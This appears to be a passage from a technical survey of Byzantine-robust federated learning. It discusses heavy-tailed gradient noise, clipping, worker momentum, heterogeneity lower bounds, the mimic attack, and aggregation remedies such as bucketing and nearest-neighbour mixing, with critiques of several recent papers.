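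Heavy tails are a separate concern from skew. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) sampled gradient noise while training nanoGPT, a small language model, on web text, and found that the noise was heavy-tailed. Its typical size also grew in proportion to the gradient, which contradicts the assumption that the noise distribution stays fixed as the parameters change.

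## Heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance

Past rounds are useful because averaging over them reduces the noise from honest workers but leaves a steady false shift intact. Most of the proofs so far assume noise with at least a finite variance. When the variance is infinite but the mean exists, the noise still averages out, but more slowly, so attackers can go undetected for longer. The practical effect depends on how heavy the tails of real gradient noise are.

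### Very large variance and infinite variance

The term "heavy-tailed" covers noise with either finite or infinite variance, so a report of heavy tails is not by itself evidence of infinite variance. *Decentralized Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Yu, Jakovetić and Kar, 2026) applies the term to any distribution whose tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential. That includes the log-normal distribution, whose moments are all finite. For example, if the logarithm of a variable is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the variable has a median of 1, a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 54. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Lee, Zaheer and Li, 2025) notes that several convergence papers use "heavy-tailed" for noise with finite variance.

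A finite dataset has only finitely many possible mini-batches, so the noise at fixed parameters has finite variance. Infinite variance is therefore a model of how the noise behaves over a limited number of draws. Suppose the noise follows the density 1.5x^(−2.5) but never exceeds 1,000. Its averages behave as if the variance were infinite until the largest draw typically reaches that limit, which takes about 1,000^1.5 ≈ 32,000 draws. A worker that averages over a few hundred rounds takes far fewer draws, so it matters only whether the tail is heavy over the range of noise sizes that occur in those rounds.

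### What the measurements show

Two early papers argued for heavy tails. In 2019 Umut Simsekli and two co-authors argued that gradient noise can approach a stable distribution. The sum of N independent draws from a stable distribution has the same distribution as one draw, scaled by N^(1/h). The Gaussian is the case h = 2, and for any smaller h the variance is infinite. Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues found that gradient noise from training BERT, an early language model, resembled a stable distribution more than a Gaussian. Armacki, Cai and Sayed (2026), in *Decentralized SGD under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, trace the assumption of a finite h-th moment to 1983 and credit Zhang and colleagues with proposing it for attention models.

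Later studies still use the estimator from the 2019 paper, which relies on this stretching. It compares the average logarithm of single noise values with that of sums of N values and calculates h from the difference. The method assumes that all the values come from one stable distribution. This assumption fails if, for example, every parameter has Gaussian noise, but the standard deviation is 1 for 99% of the parameters and 30 for the rest. If an analyst pools the noise of all these parameters and sums 100 values at a time, the estimator gives h ≈ 1.5, although no parameter has heavy tails. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* separately objected that the noise looked non-Gaussian because the batches were too small.

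Work on language models in 2026 has added evidence, though some of it is open to the same objections. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* uses the 2019 estimator and also reports that noise in randomly chosen coordinates of nanoGPT had more extreme values than Gaussian noise would. But Laplace noise also has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, and its variance is finite. The study also collected noise over successive iterations, so it may have counted changes in the true gradient as noise.

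Yu and colleagues measured the noise more directly, by subtracting the full-dataset gradient from each mini-batch gradient and recording the length of the difference. In a GPT model with 3 million parameters, these lengths had a heavier tail at epochs 6 and 10 than at the start, and came to resemble a stable distribution. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same measure for fine-tuning with the parameters held fixed, but its mini-batches contain only four examples, so the objection about batch size applies again. In *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026), a 70-million-parameter model trained on 1.4 billion tokens gave results consistent with h ≈ 1.5.

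Other papers assume the noise is heavy-tailed. Kornilov and colleagues, for example, chose language models as a test case because earlier work had found heavy-tailed noise there.

These studies make it likely that gradient noise in language models has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The evidence for infinite variance is weaker, because the estimates of h assume that the noise follows a stable distribution, which it may not. The language models studied are also far smaller than the largest ones now in use.

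Later papers on federated learning usually cite Yang, Qiu and Liu (2022), *Taming Fat-Tailed ("Heavier-Tailed" with Potentially Infinite Variance) Noise in Federated Learning*, for the finding that differing data across workers makes noise heavier-tailed. *Federated learning with heavy-tailed gradient noise and communication noise* (2026) identifies a second cause, the several local steps that workers take between messages. It adds that wireless links can also introduce heavy-tailed noise. A worker cannot remove that noise by processing its gradients more carefully, because the noise enters after the worker has sent its message.

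### How heavy tails weaken history

For stable noise with tail index h, averaging N gradients multiplies the typical noise by N^(1/h − 1). The table shows how this affects the methods that use past rounds, with all sizes relative to the typical noise of one gradient.

| Tail index h | Noise after averaging 100 gradients | Gradients needed to cut noise to a tenth | Noise in worker momentum at a = 0.01 | Rounds until a shift of 0.3 exceeds a tolerance of 4t^(1/h) |
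|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.07 | 178 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 1,000 | 0.16 | 2,370 |
| 1.2 | 0.46 | 1 million | 0.40 | 5.6 million |

With worker momentum at a = 0.01, a shift of 0.3 is more than four times the typical noise of an honest message at h = 2. At h = 1.2, the same shift is smaller than the typical noise, so a robust aggregation rule has little chance of distinguishing the shift from noise.

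The last column applies to filters that remove workers whose summed gradients drift from the rest. The filters' tolerance must now grow like t^(1/h) instead of √t, which lets attackers who know the tolerance shift their gradients further without being removed. Over 10,000 rounds, they can shift each gradient by an average of 0.19 at h = 1.5, compared with 0.04 at h = 2.

Even this tolerance is too tight. With the density 1.5x^(−2.5), the probability that an honest worker's sum exceeds k·t^(2/3) falls only like k^(−1.5), from about 3% at k = 10 to 0.1% at k = 100, whereas with Gaussian noise a slightly larger multiplier makes false alarms much rarer. To keep the probability at one in 10,000, the server needs k ≈ 464, and then a shift of 0.3 takes about 3.7 billion rounds to detect. With Gaussian noise, the same false-alarm rate at a single check allows detection after about 150 rounds.

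Memory can also prolong the effect of one extreme gradient. Suppose an honest worker computes a gradient 1,000 times as long as usual. At a = 0.01, it adds ten times the usual length to the running average, and the worker's messages look like an attack for the roughly 230 rounds this contribution takes to shrink to the usual length.

### Clipping each gradient before averaging

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, therefore clip each gradient before it enters the running average. Their main algorithm otherwise resembles Byz-NSGDM, in which workers send momentum and the server scales the aggregated result to a step of fixed length γ. Each honest worker first shortens its gradient g to length λ if it is longer,

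g̃ = g·min(1, λ/‖g‖)

and then updates its running average, which starts at zero, with g̃ instead of g. Before applying a robust aggregation rule, the server usually uses nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each message with the average of the messages closest to it.

Clipping makes the honest messages less spread out, so false messages are harder to disguise as noise when the robust rule combines them. It does not limit what Byzantine workers send, because they can skip it.

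Clipping gradients to a radius λ introduces a bias. Suppose the h-th moment of a gradient's length is at most G^h. Clipping changes a gradient g only if ‖g‖ > λ, and it then removes less than ‖g‖, which is at most ‖g‖^h/λ^(h−1). The bias is therefore at most G^h/λ^(h−1). By a similar argument, the variance after clipping is at most G^h·λ^(2−h), which is finite even when the original variance is not. With h = 1.5 and G = 1, a radius of 100 limits the bias to 0.1 and the variance to 10. Increasing the radius to 10,000 lowers the bound on the bias to 0.01 but raises the bound on the variance to 100.

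A clipping radius that is too small can reverse the average step when the noise is skewed. In the earlier example, the gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, so its mean is 4.1. Clipping at 5 changes the mean to −0.4.

The server also has to normalise gradients after aggregating them. If two honest workers have gradients of 3 and −1, the average is 1, but scaling each to length 1 first makes them cancel. Armacki and colleagues show a related failure in networks without a server, where local normalisation left training stuck at its starting point on a simple quadratic loss, while clipped and ordinary SGD both reached the minimum.

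### The error terms and the rate

Tao and colleagues bound the average length of the true gradient over T rounds. Let F_0 be the excess loss at the start, p the accepted probability of failure and C = ln(3T/p). Up to constants, the bound is the sum of seven terms:

- F_0/(γT), from the distance the training has to cover
- Lγ/a, from outdated gradients in the running averages
- G/(aT), because the averages start at zero
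- G^h/λ^(h−1), the clipping bias
- (√κ + 1/n)·aλC, from the largest gradients that clipping lets through
- (√κ + 1/√n)·√(aG^h·λ^(2−h)·C), from the ordinary randomness of the clipped gradients
- √κ·ζ, from differences between the workers' data

The coefficient κ appears because a robust rule's error can be as large as √κ times the spread of the honest messages. With nearest-neighbour mixing, κ is proportional to δ as long as δ is bounded away from one half.

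Only the last term remains however long the training runs. To shrink the others, the operator first sets λ to about G/a^(1/h), leaving out logarithms. The clipping bias and the noise are then both of order G·a^((h−1)/h). The best step length makes the first two terms of order 1/√(aT). Setting these two quantities equal gives a = T^(−h/(3h−2)), and a total that shrinks like

T^(−(h−1)/(3h−2))

The next table gives the resulting settings, without constants or logarithms.

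| Tail index h | Rate | Weight a for 10,000 rounds | Clipping radius λ for 10,000 rounds | Increase in rounds to halve the vanishing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/4) | 0.01 | 10G | 16 times |
| 1.5 | T^(−1/5) | 0.004 | 40G | 32 times |
| 1.2 | T^(−1/8) | 0.001 | 316G | 256 times |

Heavier tails thus call for longer averages and a larger clipping radius. By Markov's inequality, the share of gradients that exceed the radius λ is at most (G/λ)^h, which equals a with these settings. Each worker therefore clips at most about one gradient per averaging window of 1/a rounds.

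The exponent cannot be improved under these assumptions. Armacki and colleagues attribute the matching lower bound to Zhang and colleagues, who proved it for training without attackers. *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) proves the same exponent for methods such as Muon, which measure errors in a way that suits weight matrices. If the matrix's larger dimension is big enough, the number of gradients needed also grows in proportion to its smaller dimension.

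An operator who wants this rate has to know h, which the measurements above show is hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues use normalised steps without clipping, in a network with no attackers, and their rate drops to T^(−(h−1)/(2h)) when h is unknown. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many rounds at h = 1.5 and 4,096 times as many at h = 1.2.

### Guarantees for a single run

The earlier proofs for worker momentum bound the average error over many hypothetical runs, but people usually train a large model only once. If the average error is at most ε, Markov's inequality guarantees only that a single run's error stays below 100ε with probability at least 99%, or below 10,000ε with probability at least 99.99%.

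A high-probability guarantee avoids this because its bound depends on the failure probability only through a logarithm. In Tao and colleagues' bound, lowering the allowed failure probability from 1% to 0.01% over 10,000 rounds raises C from 14.9 to 19.5. ByzantineSGD and SafeguardSGD already had such guarantees, but for bounded noise. Tao and colleagues describe theirs as the first for Byzantine-robust federated learning under heavy-tailed noise.

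Clipping makes this possible by limiting every gradient to length at most λ, so that concentration inequalities for bounded vectors apply. Without clipping, a single round can contain a gradient so large that its contribution can be controlled only by waiting for more rounds. Clipping also adds the fifth term in the list.

That term also worsens the guarantee's dependence on δ. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + √δ for a single run, but to 1/n + δ for the average over runs, which Tao and colleagues analyse in an appendix. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, these sums are 0.49 and 0.24, so the single-run guarantee, which is stronger, takes about twice as many rounds. Tao and colleagues call the difference inherent to high-probability analysis under heavy tails, but they explain it through their own proof and give no lower bound, so a sharper proof might remove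 it.

### The assumption of bounded gradients

Tao and colleagues assume a bound on the h-th moments of both the noise and the raw gradient at every parameter vector. Lee and colleagues explain why the assumption on the raw gradient is much stronger. The length of an average is at most the average length, so a bound G on the raw gradient's moment forces the true gradient to be no longer than G everywhere. The loss x²/2 violates this because its gradient, x, is unbounded, but it can still satisfy the assumption on the noise.

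Fixed-length steps partly justify the gradient bound G, because the parameters can move at most γT from their starting point, which limits the gradient in any one run. With the theorem's settings, however, γT grows like T^((h−1)/(3h−2)). If G had to grow at that rate, it would cancel all the improvement from longer training.

The assumption may still be unnecessary. Armacki and colleagues prove a high-probability guarantee for clipped SGD that assumes only a bound on the noise and a limit on how much the workers' true gradients differ. Their guarantee has the best possible order in T, and they show that adding honest workers speeds up training, but they do not consider Byzantine workers.

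### Why the theorem for momentum clipping fails

In a second algorithm, Tao and colleagues clip the running average instead of the individual gradients. They claim the same rate for it, and call the two approaches equivalent. The proof relies on a lemma stating that

E‖m_t‖^h ≤ a^(h−1)·G^h

in every round. A constant gradient of length G is a counterexample. The running average then has length (1 − (1 − a)^t)·G, which approaches G. At a = 0.01 and h = 1.5, the lemma allows a length of at most 0.22G, but the average reaches 0.63G after 100 rounds. The mistake is a step that replaces the h-th power of a sum with the sum of the h-th powers. For h > 1 this can make the result too small: (1 + 1)^1.5 is 2.83, while 1^1.5 + 1^1.5 is 2. The lemma treats the gradient itself as if it averaged out like noise.

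The error also affects the theorem, because the clipping radius comes from the lemma and shrinks as T grows. Suppose there are three honest workers, no attackers and no noise. Each worker's loss is (x − c)²/2, with c equal to 0, 0 and 3, except that its slope levels off at 3 far from the minimum to keep gradients bounded. The average gradient is zero at x = 1.

For 10,000 rounds, h = 2 and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's radius is about 0.09. Near x = 0 the third worker's momentum is close to −3, and clipping shrinks it to −0.09. The other two workers balance this at x = 0.045, so the parameter settles there, where the average gradient is still −0.96. With more rounds the radius gets smaller and the parameter settles closer to 0, so the gradient approaches −1, although by the theorem its length should tend to zero.

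The first algorithm avoids this failure because its radius grows with T. In the same example the radius is about 20, so the workers clip nothing. A radius that does not shrink below the length of the true gradients could probably fix momentum clipping, but the claimed rate would then need a new proof.

### Tests with ten workers

Tao and colleagues trained image classifiers with ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Most tests used a small network with one hidden layer and ran for 1,000 epochs. Each honest worker had very different proportions of the ten classes. The baseline, from Allouah and colleagues, combines worker momentum with nearest-neighbour mixing and a robust rule. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without gradient clipping.

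| Rule after mixing | Small-shift attack | Negated gradients | *Fall of Empires* attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 36.9% → 40.5% | 18.6% → 21.7% | 44.0% → 48.7% |
| Krum | 43.9% → 47.9% | 44.3% → 48.3% | 44.0% → 48.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2% → 39.9% | 17.6% → 24.6% | 44.8% → 48.7% |

Gradient clipping raised accuracy in every combination of rule and attack, by three to seven percentage points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST the gain was usually two to five points, but about 15 with the geometric median and the trimmed mean when attackers negated their gradients. Momentum clipping did about as well as gradient clipping overall, though its accuracy fluctuated more in some tests. When Tao and colleagues raised the share of Byzantine workers from 0 to 40%, accuracy fell much faster without clipping. Clipping also helped with ResNet-18, a larger network that was more accurate overall.

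These results support clipping as a practical measure but provide little evidence about infinite variance. Tao and colleagues varied how much the workers' data differed as a proxy for tail weight, because earlier work had found that differing data makes noise heavier-tailed. But differing data also harms training directly, through the term √κ·ζ, so the tests cannot separate the two effects. Part of the earlier evidence concerns workers that take several local steps between messages, whereas here they send an update after every gradient. A direct test would give all workers the same data and add artificial noise with a known h.

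The comparison of the baseline under different noise conditions has the same weakness. Its accuracy was 39% to 47% in "heavy-tailed" conditions and 46% to 57% in "light-tailed" ones, but the paper doesn't estimate h for either.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from clipping. The method of Allouah and colleagues takes ordinary steps, while the new algorithms normalise theirs. If the baseline followed the original, the tests changed both clipping and normalisation. The tests used clipping radii from 0 to 1, with the best results at 0.4 to 0.6, while the theorem's radius is many times G and rarely has any effect. Unless typical gradients were much shorter than 0.4, workers in the tests clipped most of the gradients they computed.

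In another experiment, without attackers, worker momentum with plain averaging led to sudden collapses in accuracy on CIFAR-10, and robust aggregation prevented them. One would expect this if honest workers occasionally send extreme messages, since a robust rule works the same way whether or not such a message is malicious.

### Finite variance in each coordinate

Tao and colleagues cite one earlier study of Byzantine workers and heavy tails, which has the same first author. That study, *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning at Edge* (Tao, Cui and colleagues, 2023), assumes only that each coordinate of the gradient has a second moment of at most v. This still implies finite variance, because the second moments of d coordinates add up to at most dv, but it is weaker than the usual condition because the total may grow with the size of the model. For a million parameters and v = 1, the typical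 length of a gradient can be as large as 1,000.

Their method uses no history, so the set of Byzantine workers may change at any time. In every round, each worker uses all its samples to estimate the mean of each coordinate, with a formula that limits the influence of extreme values. The server then takes a coordinate-wise trimmed mean of these estimates.

If each of n workers has N samples, the squared error is, up to logarithms, of order

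d²(δ²/N + 1/(nN))

with high probability. For a fixed number of parameters this is the best possible dependence on δ, n and N. The factor d² makes it uninformative for large models, though. With a million parameters and δ = 0.1, the first term stays above 1 unless each worker has at least 10 billion samples.

### Byz-Clip21-SGD2M

Some algorithms clip for reasons unrelated to heavy tails. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines robust aggregation, two layers of momentum and clipping in an algorithm called Byz-Clip21-SGD2M. It is designed to withstand Byzantine workers while providing differential privacy, which limits how much an observer can learn about any single training example. Workers add Gaussian noise to their updates before sending them, and clipping limits how much noise they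 need to hide one example's influence.

The guarantee holds with high probability and, like that of Tao and colleagues, depends on the failure probability only through logarithms. It assumes sub-Gaussian gradient noise but not bounded gradients, which several earlier methods for combining privacy with Byzantine robustness require. The Gaussian noise that workers add for privacy is sub-Gaussian, but the noise from sampling data may not be.

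A method by Karimireddy and colleagues needs only finite variance, although it offers no privacy and bounds only the average over runs. Islamov and colleagues include it in their comparison, so they overstate when they describe their own assumptions as the weakest among the methods compared. The noise conditions differ widely in how often they allow large values. Sub-Gaussian noise almost never reaches ten times its scale s, while noise with a finite moment of order 1.5 can exceed ten times its bound σ in up to 3.2% of messages.

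The experiments tested the algorithm on small networks trained on MNIST, not on the language models for which the evidence of heavy tails is strongest. The algorithm's theorem allows unbounded gradients but assumes light-tailed noise, while the theorem for gradient clipping allows infinite variance but assumes bounded gradients. Neither theorem covers noise of infinite variance on a loss as simple as x²/2, whose gradient is unbounded.

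## Workers with different data

Averaging over past rounds works because the noise in an honest worker's gradients changes from round to round. When workers hold different data, part of the difference between their gradients persists across rounds, so averaging doesn't remove it. For example, a phone whose owner writes in Welsh computes gradients that differ from the other phones' gradients in the same way every round.

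The heterogeneity ζ² measures this lasting part. It is the average squared distance between an honest worker's true gradient and the common gradient, which is the average over all honest workers. If σ² = 1 and ζ² = 0.25, a raw gradient has an expected squared distance of 1.25 from the common gradient. Worker momentum shrinks only the noise. As Malinovsky and colleagues write, "Momentum does not attenuate persistent heterogeneity". The expected squared distance therefore falls to about 0.303 at a = 0.1 and 0.255 at a = 0.01, but never below 0.25.

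Attackers can hide in the remaining differences between honest messages for as long as training lasts. With identical data and a = 0.01, honest messages typically lie 0.07 from the common gradient. Here, where workers have different data, they lie 0.5 away, so a false shift can be seven times larger without standing out, and the excess loss can be about 50 times higher.

### Two assignments of data

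Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that no algorithm can avoid an error of order δζ². They constructed two problems that look the same to the server, as in the earlier lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms.

1. In problem A every worker is honest. The first δn workers have the loss (μ/2)x² − (ζ/√δ)x, and the others have (μ/2)x². The average loss is (μ/2)x² − Gx with G = ζ√δ, so its gradient is μx − G. The heterogeneity is ζ²(1 − δ), which is within the permitted ζ².
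2. In problem B the first δn workers are Byzantine. The honest workers all have the loss (μ/2)x², so the gradient of their average loss is μx.
3. The Byzantine workers in problem B follow the protocol exactly, but with the loss that the first δn workers have in problem A. The server therefore receives the same messages from the same workers in both problems, and its output x̂ is the same.
4. The two gradients at x̂ differ by G, so at least one of them has length G/2 or more. Its square is at least δζ²/4.

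With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, and ζ² = 0.25, the squared gradient cannot be guaranteed to fall below 0.0125. At μ = 0.1 the two minima are 2.24 apart, and the best compromise lies halfway between them, with an excess loss of 0.0625 in either problem. (The printed bound on the excess loss, δζ²/(4μ), is twice what the construction supports.)

Unlike the earlier bound, this one still holds when the server keeps a record of each worker, because each worker's complete record is the same in both problems. It also requires no gradient noise or minimum number of workers, and it holds however long training runs.

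Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that worker momentum with a suitable robust rule reaches an error of order δζ², which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) had earlier guaranteed an error of order ζ² when up to a quarter of workers are Byzantine. Ignoring constants, that bound is a hundred times larger when 1% of workers are Byzantine.

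### The mimic attack

Attackers can exploit differences in workers' data without fabricating messages. In the mimic attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, all the Byzantine workers copy the messages of one honest worker. With five attackers among 25 workers, the server receives that worker's message six times. A plain average gives that worker's data 24% of the weight, instead of the 5% it would have among the 20 honest workers alone.

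The attackers choose a target by watching the honest workers' messages for about one epoch and finding the direction in which those messages vary most. They then copy the worker furthest along that direction.

The copies have little effect on plain averaging, because they move the result by only δ times the target's distance from the honest average. They affect median-like rules more. Suppose each honest gradient is +1 or −1 at random in every coordinate, so the true average is near zero. The coordinate-wise median takes the target's value in about 92% of coordinates, compared with 58% if all 25 workers are honest. Krum selects the copied vector, because that vector has five neighbours at distance zero.

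Karimireddy and colleagues argue that a server cannot filter out the copies, since each one looks like a real worker's message. But exact copies are easy to spot, as they are in the small-shift attack, so the attackers would have to add a little noise to each one.

### Bucketing

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is to average across workers before applying the robust rule. One round of bucketing goes as follows.

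1. The server shuffles the n messages at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s messages.
3. It averages the messages in each bucket.
4. It applies a robust rule to the bucket averages.

The expected squared distance between two honest buckets is 1/s of that between two honest messages. In the example with +1 and −1, a random pair of honest messages averages to zero half the time, so the median of these averages is usually zero.

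However, bucketing lets one Byzantine message spoil a whole bucket, which raises the Byzantine share from δ to as much as sδ, where s is the bucket size. With buckets of two, 25 workers form 13 buckets, and five attackers can spoil five of them, or 38%. With buckets of three, there are only nine buckets, and the same attackers could spoil five, a majority.

When Byzantine workers are rare, the server can use larger buckets. The error of Krum and the two medians then shrinks in proportion to δ, which does not happen without bucketing. Since bucketing acts within a single round, it is easy to combine with worker momentum.

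The table shows accuracy on MNIST under the mimic attack, without momentum, when five of the 25 workers were Byzantine. For the columns with different data, Karimireddy and colleagues sorted the images by digit before dividing them among the workers.

| Rule | Same data | Different data | Different data, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
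| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing also helped in a test with no attackers. Each of the 24 workers held a portion of a dataset sorted by digit, and the most common digit had about 500 times as many images as the rarest. Bucketing raised the accuracy of the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6%, while plain averaging reached 98.7%.

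Based on these results, Karimireddy and colleagues recommended centered clipping, but they did not test it against the ROP attack, which targets the clipping centre.

The guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random shuffles. An unlucky shuffle can pair similar workers, +1 with +1 and −1 with −1, which leaves the bucket averages as spread out as the original messages.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

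Allouah and colleagues replace the shuffle with a procedure that involves no chance. Let f = δn be the number of Byzantine workers.

1. For each message, the server computes the distance to every other message.
2. It selects the n − f nearest messages, counting the message itself.
3. It replaces the message with the average of those n − f.
4. It applies a robust rule to the n mixed messages.

Suppose five honest workers send 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which average 2, and two Byzantine workers each send 10. The plain median is 3. After mixing, every honest message becomes 2 and both Byzantine messages become 5.8, so the median equals the honest average of 2.

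False messages near the honest ones are harder to handle. If the attackers send 4.5 instead, mixing changes the messages 3, 4 and both copies of 4.5 to 3.6, so the median is also 3.6. The plain median would still be 3, so mixing has made the result worse.

For a rule with coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing gives a new coefficient of at most

8(κ + 1)·f/(n − f)

which shrinks in proportion to δ if κ is bounded. For the geometric median with 1% of workers Byzantine, the bound falls from about 4.1 to 0.41. At δ = 0.2 it rises from 7.1 to 16, so the theorem promises an improvement only when fewer than about 10% of workers are Byzantine. The trimmed mean already has a κ of order δ, and mixing does not improve its guarantee.

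The experimental results are more favourable than the theorem. Allouah and colleagues trained on MNIST with very different data on each of 17 workers, four of them Byzantine. They used worker momentum with a = 0.1 and tried five attacks, including mimic. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack lowered it most. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
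|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

These figures use the highest accuracy at any point in a run, which makes every method look better. Mixing was not the best choice against every attack. Under the small-shift attack, the geometric median reached 92.0% accuracy without mixing and 81.3% with it. An operator who cannot predict the attack still has good reason to prefer the method with the highest worst-case accuracy.

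Comparing all pairs of messages takes time proportional to dn², where d is the number of parameters. Tao and colleagues speed this up with random projections, which shorten each vector while roughly preserving distances. They give the server's running time as n³ log n. That can include only the search for neighbours, because the server must also average the full vectors, which takes time that grows with d.

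Bucketing and mixing bring ordinary rules closer to the floor but can't lower it, since the proof covers every algorithm. In tests of Byzantine-Robust Muon with bucketing, Malinovsky and colleagues varied how much the workers' data differed while eight of 25 workers sent a negative multiple of the honest average. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.1% with similar data, 86.9% with moderately different data and 69.1% with very different data. Without an attack, the same method reached 88.0% on the very different data, so most of the drop in accuracy came from the combination of attackers and differing data.

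### When the floor shrinks or disappears

An operator who owns the whole dataset can shuffle it before dividing it among the workers, which makes ζ² small. Some difference remains because each worker holds a finite sample. Data and Diggavi's bound on this remaining difference is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of samples per worker. Shuffling is impossible when the data must stay on the workers' devices.

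The error floor also disappears if one model fits every worker's data. All honest gradients then reach zero at the same point, so they differ less as training approaches it, and attackers have a harder time disguising malicious gradients as honest ones. Karimireddy and colleagues model this by replacing the constant bound ζ² with B²‖∇f‖². A robust rule's error is then at most √κ·B times the length of the gradient. If κB² is below 1, the aggregated vector points in a useful direction however small the gradient becomes.

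Their theorem requires B² < 1/(60cδ), which is 0.083 for c = 1 and δ = 0.2. They measured B² while training on MNIST, and it was smaller in networks with more parameters. Large image classifiers can often fit all their training images, but a language model that sees most of its text only once usually cannot fit all of that text, so its floor is unlikely to vanish.

*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) limits the disagreement between workers' gradients to ζ² + B²‖∇f‖², because a constant limit would rule out even linear regression. Suppose two workers fit y = θx, and one holds the point (1, 0) and the other holds (2, 0). Their gradients are θ and 4θ, so their disagreement grows without bound as θ grows. With B² = 0.36, the limit holds for every θ, even with ζ² = 0.

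Such growth also lowers the share of attackers that any method can tolerate. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2023 lower bound of order

δζ²/(1 − (2 + B²)δ)

which becomes infinite as δ approaches 1/(2 + B²). At B² = 1, that is one third of the workers instead of one half.

A third condition, 2f-redundancy, concerns where the minima of the workers' losses lie. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) cites a proof that a server can find the exact minimum if and only if this condition holds. It requires any n − 2f workers, taken from a group of n − f, to have the same minima as the whole group. With 25 workers and f = 5, any 15 must have the same minima as the 20 they came from. The number is n − 2f because f Byzantine workers can pass as honest while f honest ones look suspicious.

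Workers with identical data meet this condition trivially. *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) points out that workers with different data can also meet it, if n − 2f honest workers hold enough information to solve the problem. Noise makes exact redundancy hard to achieve in practice. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes an approximate version, in which nearly equal minima allow a nearly correct answer.

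### The optimal number of gradients

The floor limits the final error but does not determine how fast training can approach it. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, studied both questions together. They split the length of the final gradient into a permanent part, of order √κ·ζ, and a part ε that shrinks with more computation. For non-convex losses, the number of stochastic gradients each honest worker must compute is at least of order

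LF_0·[κσ²/ε⁴ + σ²/((1 − δ)n·ε⁴) + 1/ε²]

where L is the smoothness constant and F_0 the excess loss at the start. The heterogeneity ζ does not appear, so differing data raises the floor without slowing the approach to it. Extra workers shrink only the middle term. With 25 workers and δ = 0.2, κ is at least 1/3 for any rule, which makes the first term nearly seven times the second.

Shi and colleagues match this bound, up to logarithms, by combining large mini-batches with Nesterov acceleration, a standard way to speed up gradient descent. The practical gain may be small, because worker momentum with a robust rule already had the same leading terms. They also call their method optimal for strongly convex losses, but its guarantee depends more heavily on the condition number L/μ than the lower bound does. At a condition number of 100, the guaranteed floor is ten times higher than in the lower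 bound, and the noise terms are 1,000 times larger.

Their lower bound is for the worst rule that a given κ allows, so a particular rule may do better, but no rule can get below the floor of order δζ².

In 2026 Ruan and colleagues extended the worst-rule analysis to differences between workers that grow with the gradient. They proved that the floor on the squared gradient is of order κζ²/(1 − κB²), with or without momentum. With κ = 0.84, the earlier bound for the trimmed mean at δ = 0.1, the floor is about six times higher at B² = 1 than at B² = 0. Their proof uses exact gradients, so reducing the noise cannot lower the floor.

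### Unusual data can look like an attack

These limits are a problem for filters that remove workers whose summed gradients drift from the rest. If σ = 1 and the tolerance is 4√t, an honest worker whose true gradient differs from the common one by 0.5 has a sum that crosses the tolerance after 64 rounds. Raising the tolerance to 0.5t + 4√t would protect this worker, but attackers could then shift every gradient by 0.5 indefinitely.

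Removing such workers can prevent the model from learning a whole class. Karimireddy and colleagues divided sorted MNIST images among 20 honest workers, so that each held roughly half the images of one digit. Banning the two workers with the sevens would leave the model with no sevens to train on.

A server that removes the first five workers finds the exact solution to problem B of the lower bound, but in problem A it is left with a squared gradient of δζ² = 0.05. A server that keeps them and averages all the workers finds the exact solution to problem A but has the same error in problem B. A point halfway between the two solutions has an error of 0.0125 in both problems. Wrongly removing or keeping the workers therefore gives four times the error of the compromise, and a longer record does not make the choice more reliable.

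The server can still use training history to detect attackers whose messages don't fit any fixed dataset, but not a worker that follows the protocol on false data. The first group includes workers that behave honestly at first and then reverse their gradients. To detect a worker with false data, the server needs evidence other than the messages, such as a check of the data itself, which is usually forbidden in federated learning.

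## Changing identities, partial participation and delays

Every method that keeps a record of individual workers relies on the same workers being Byzantine throughout training. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group can be Byzantine in each round, their lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms applies to every algorithm, and convergence is impossible.

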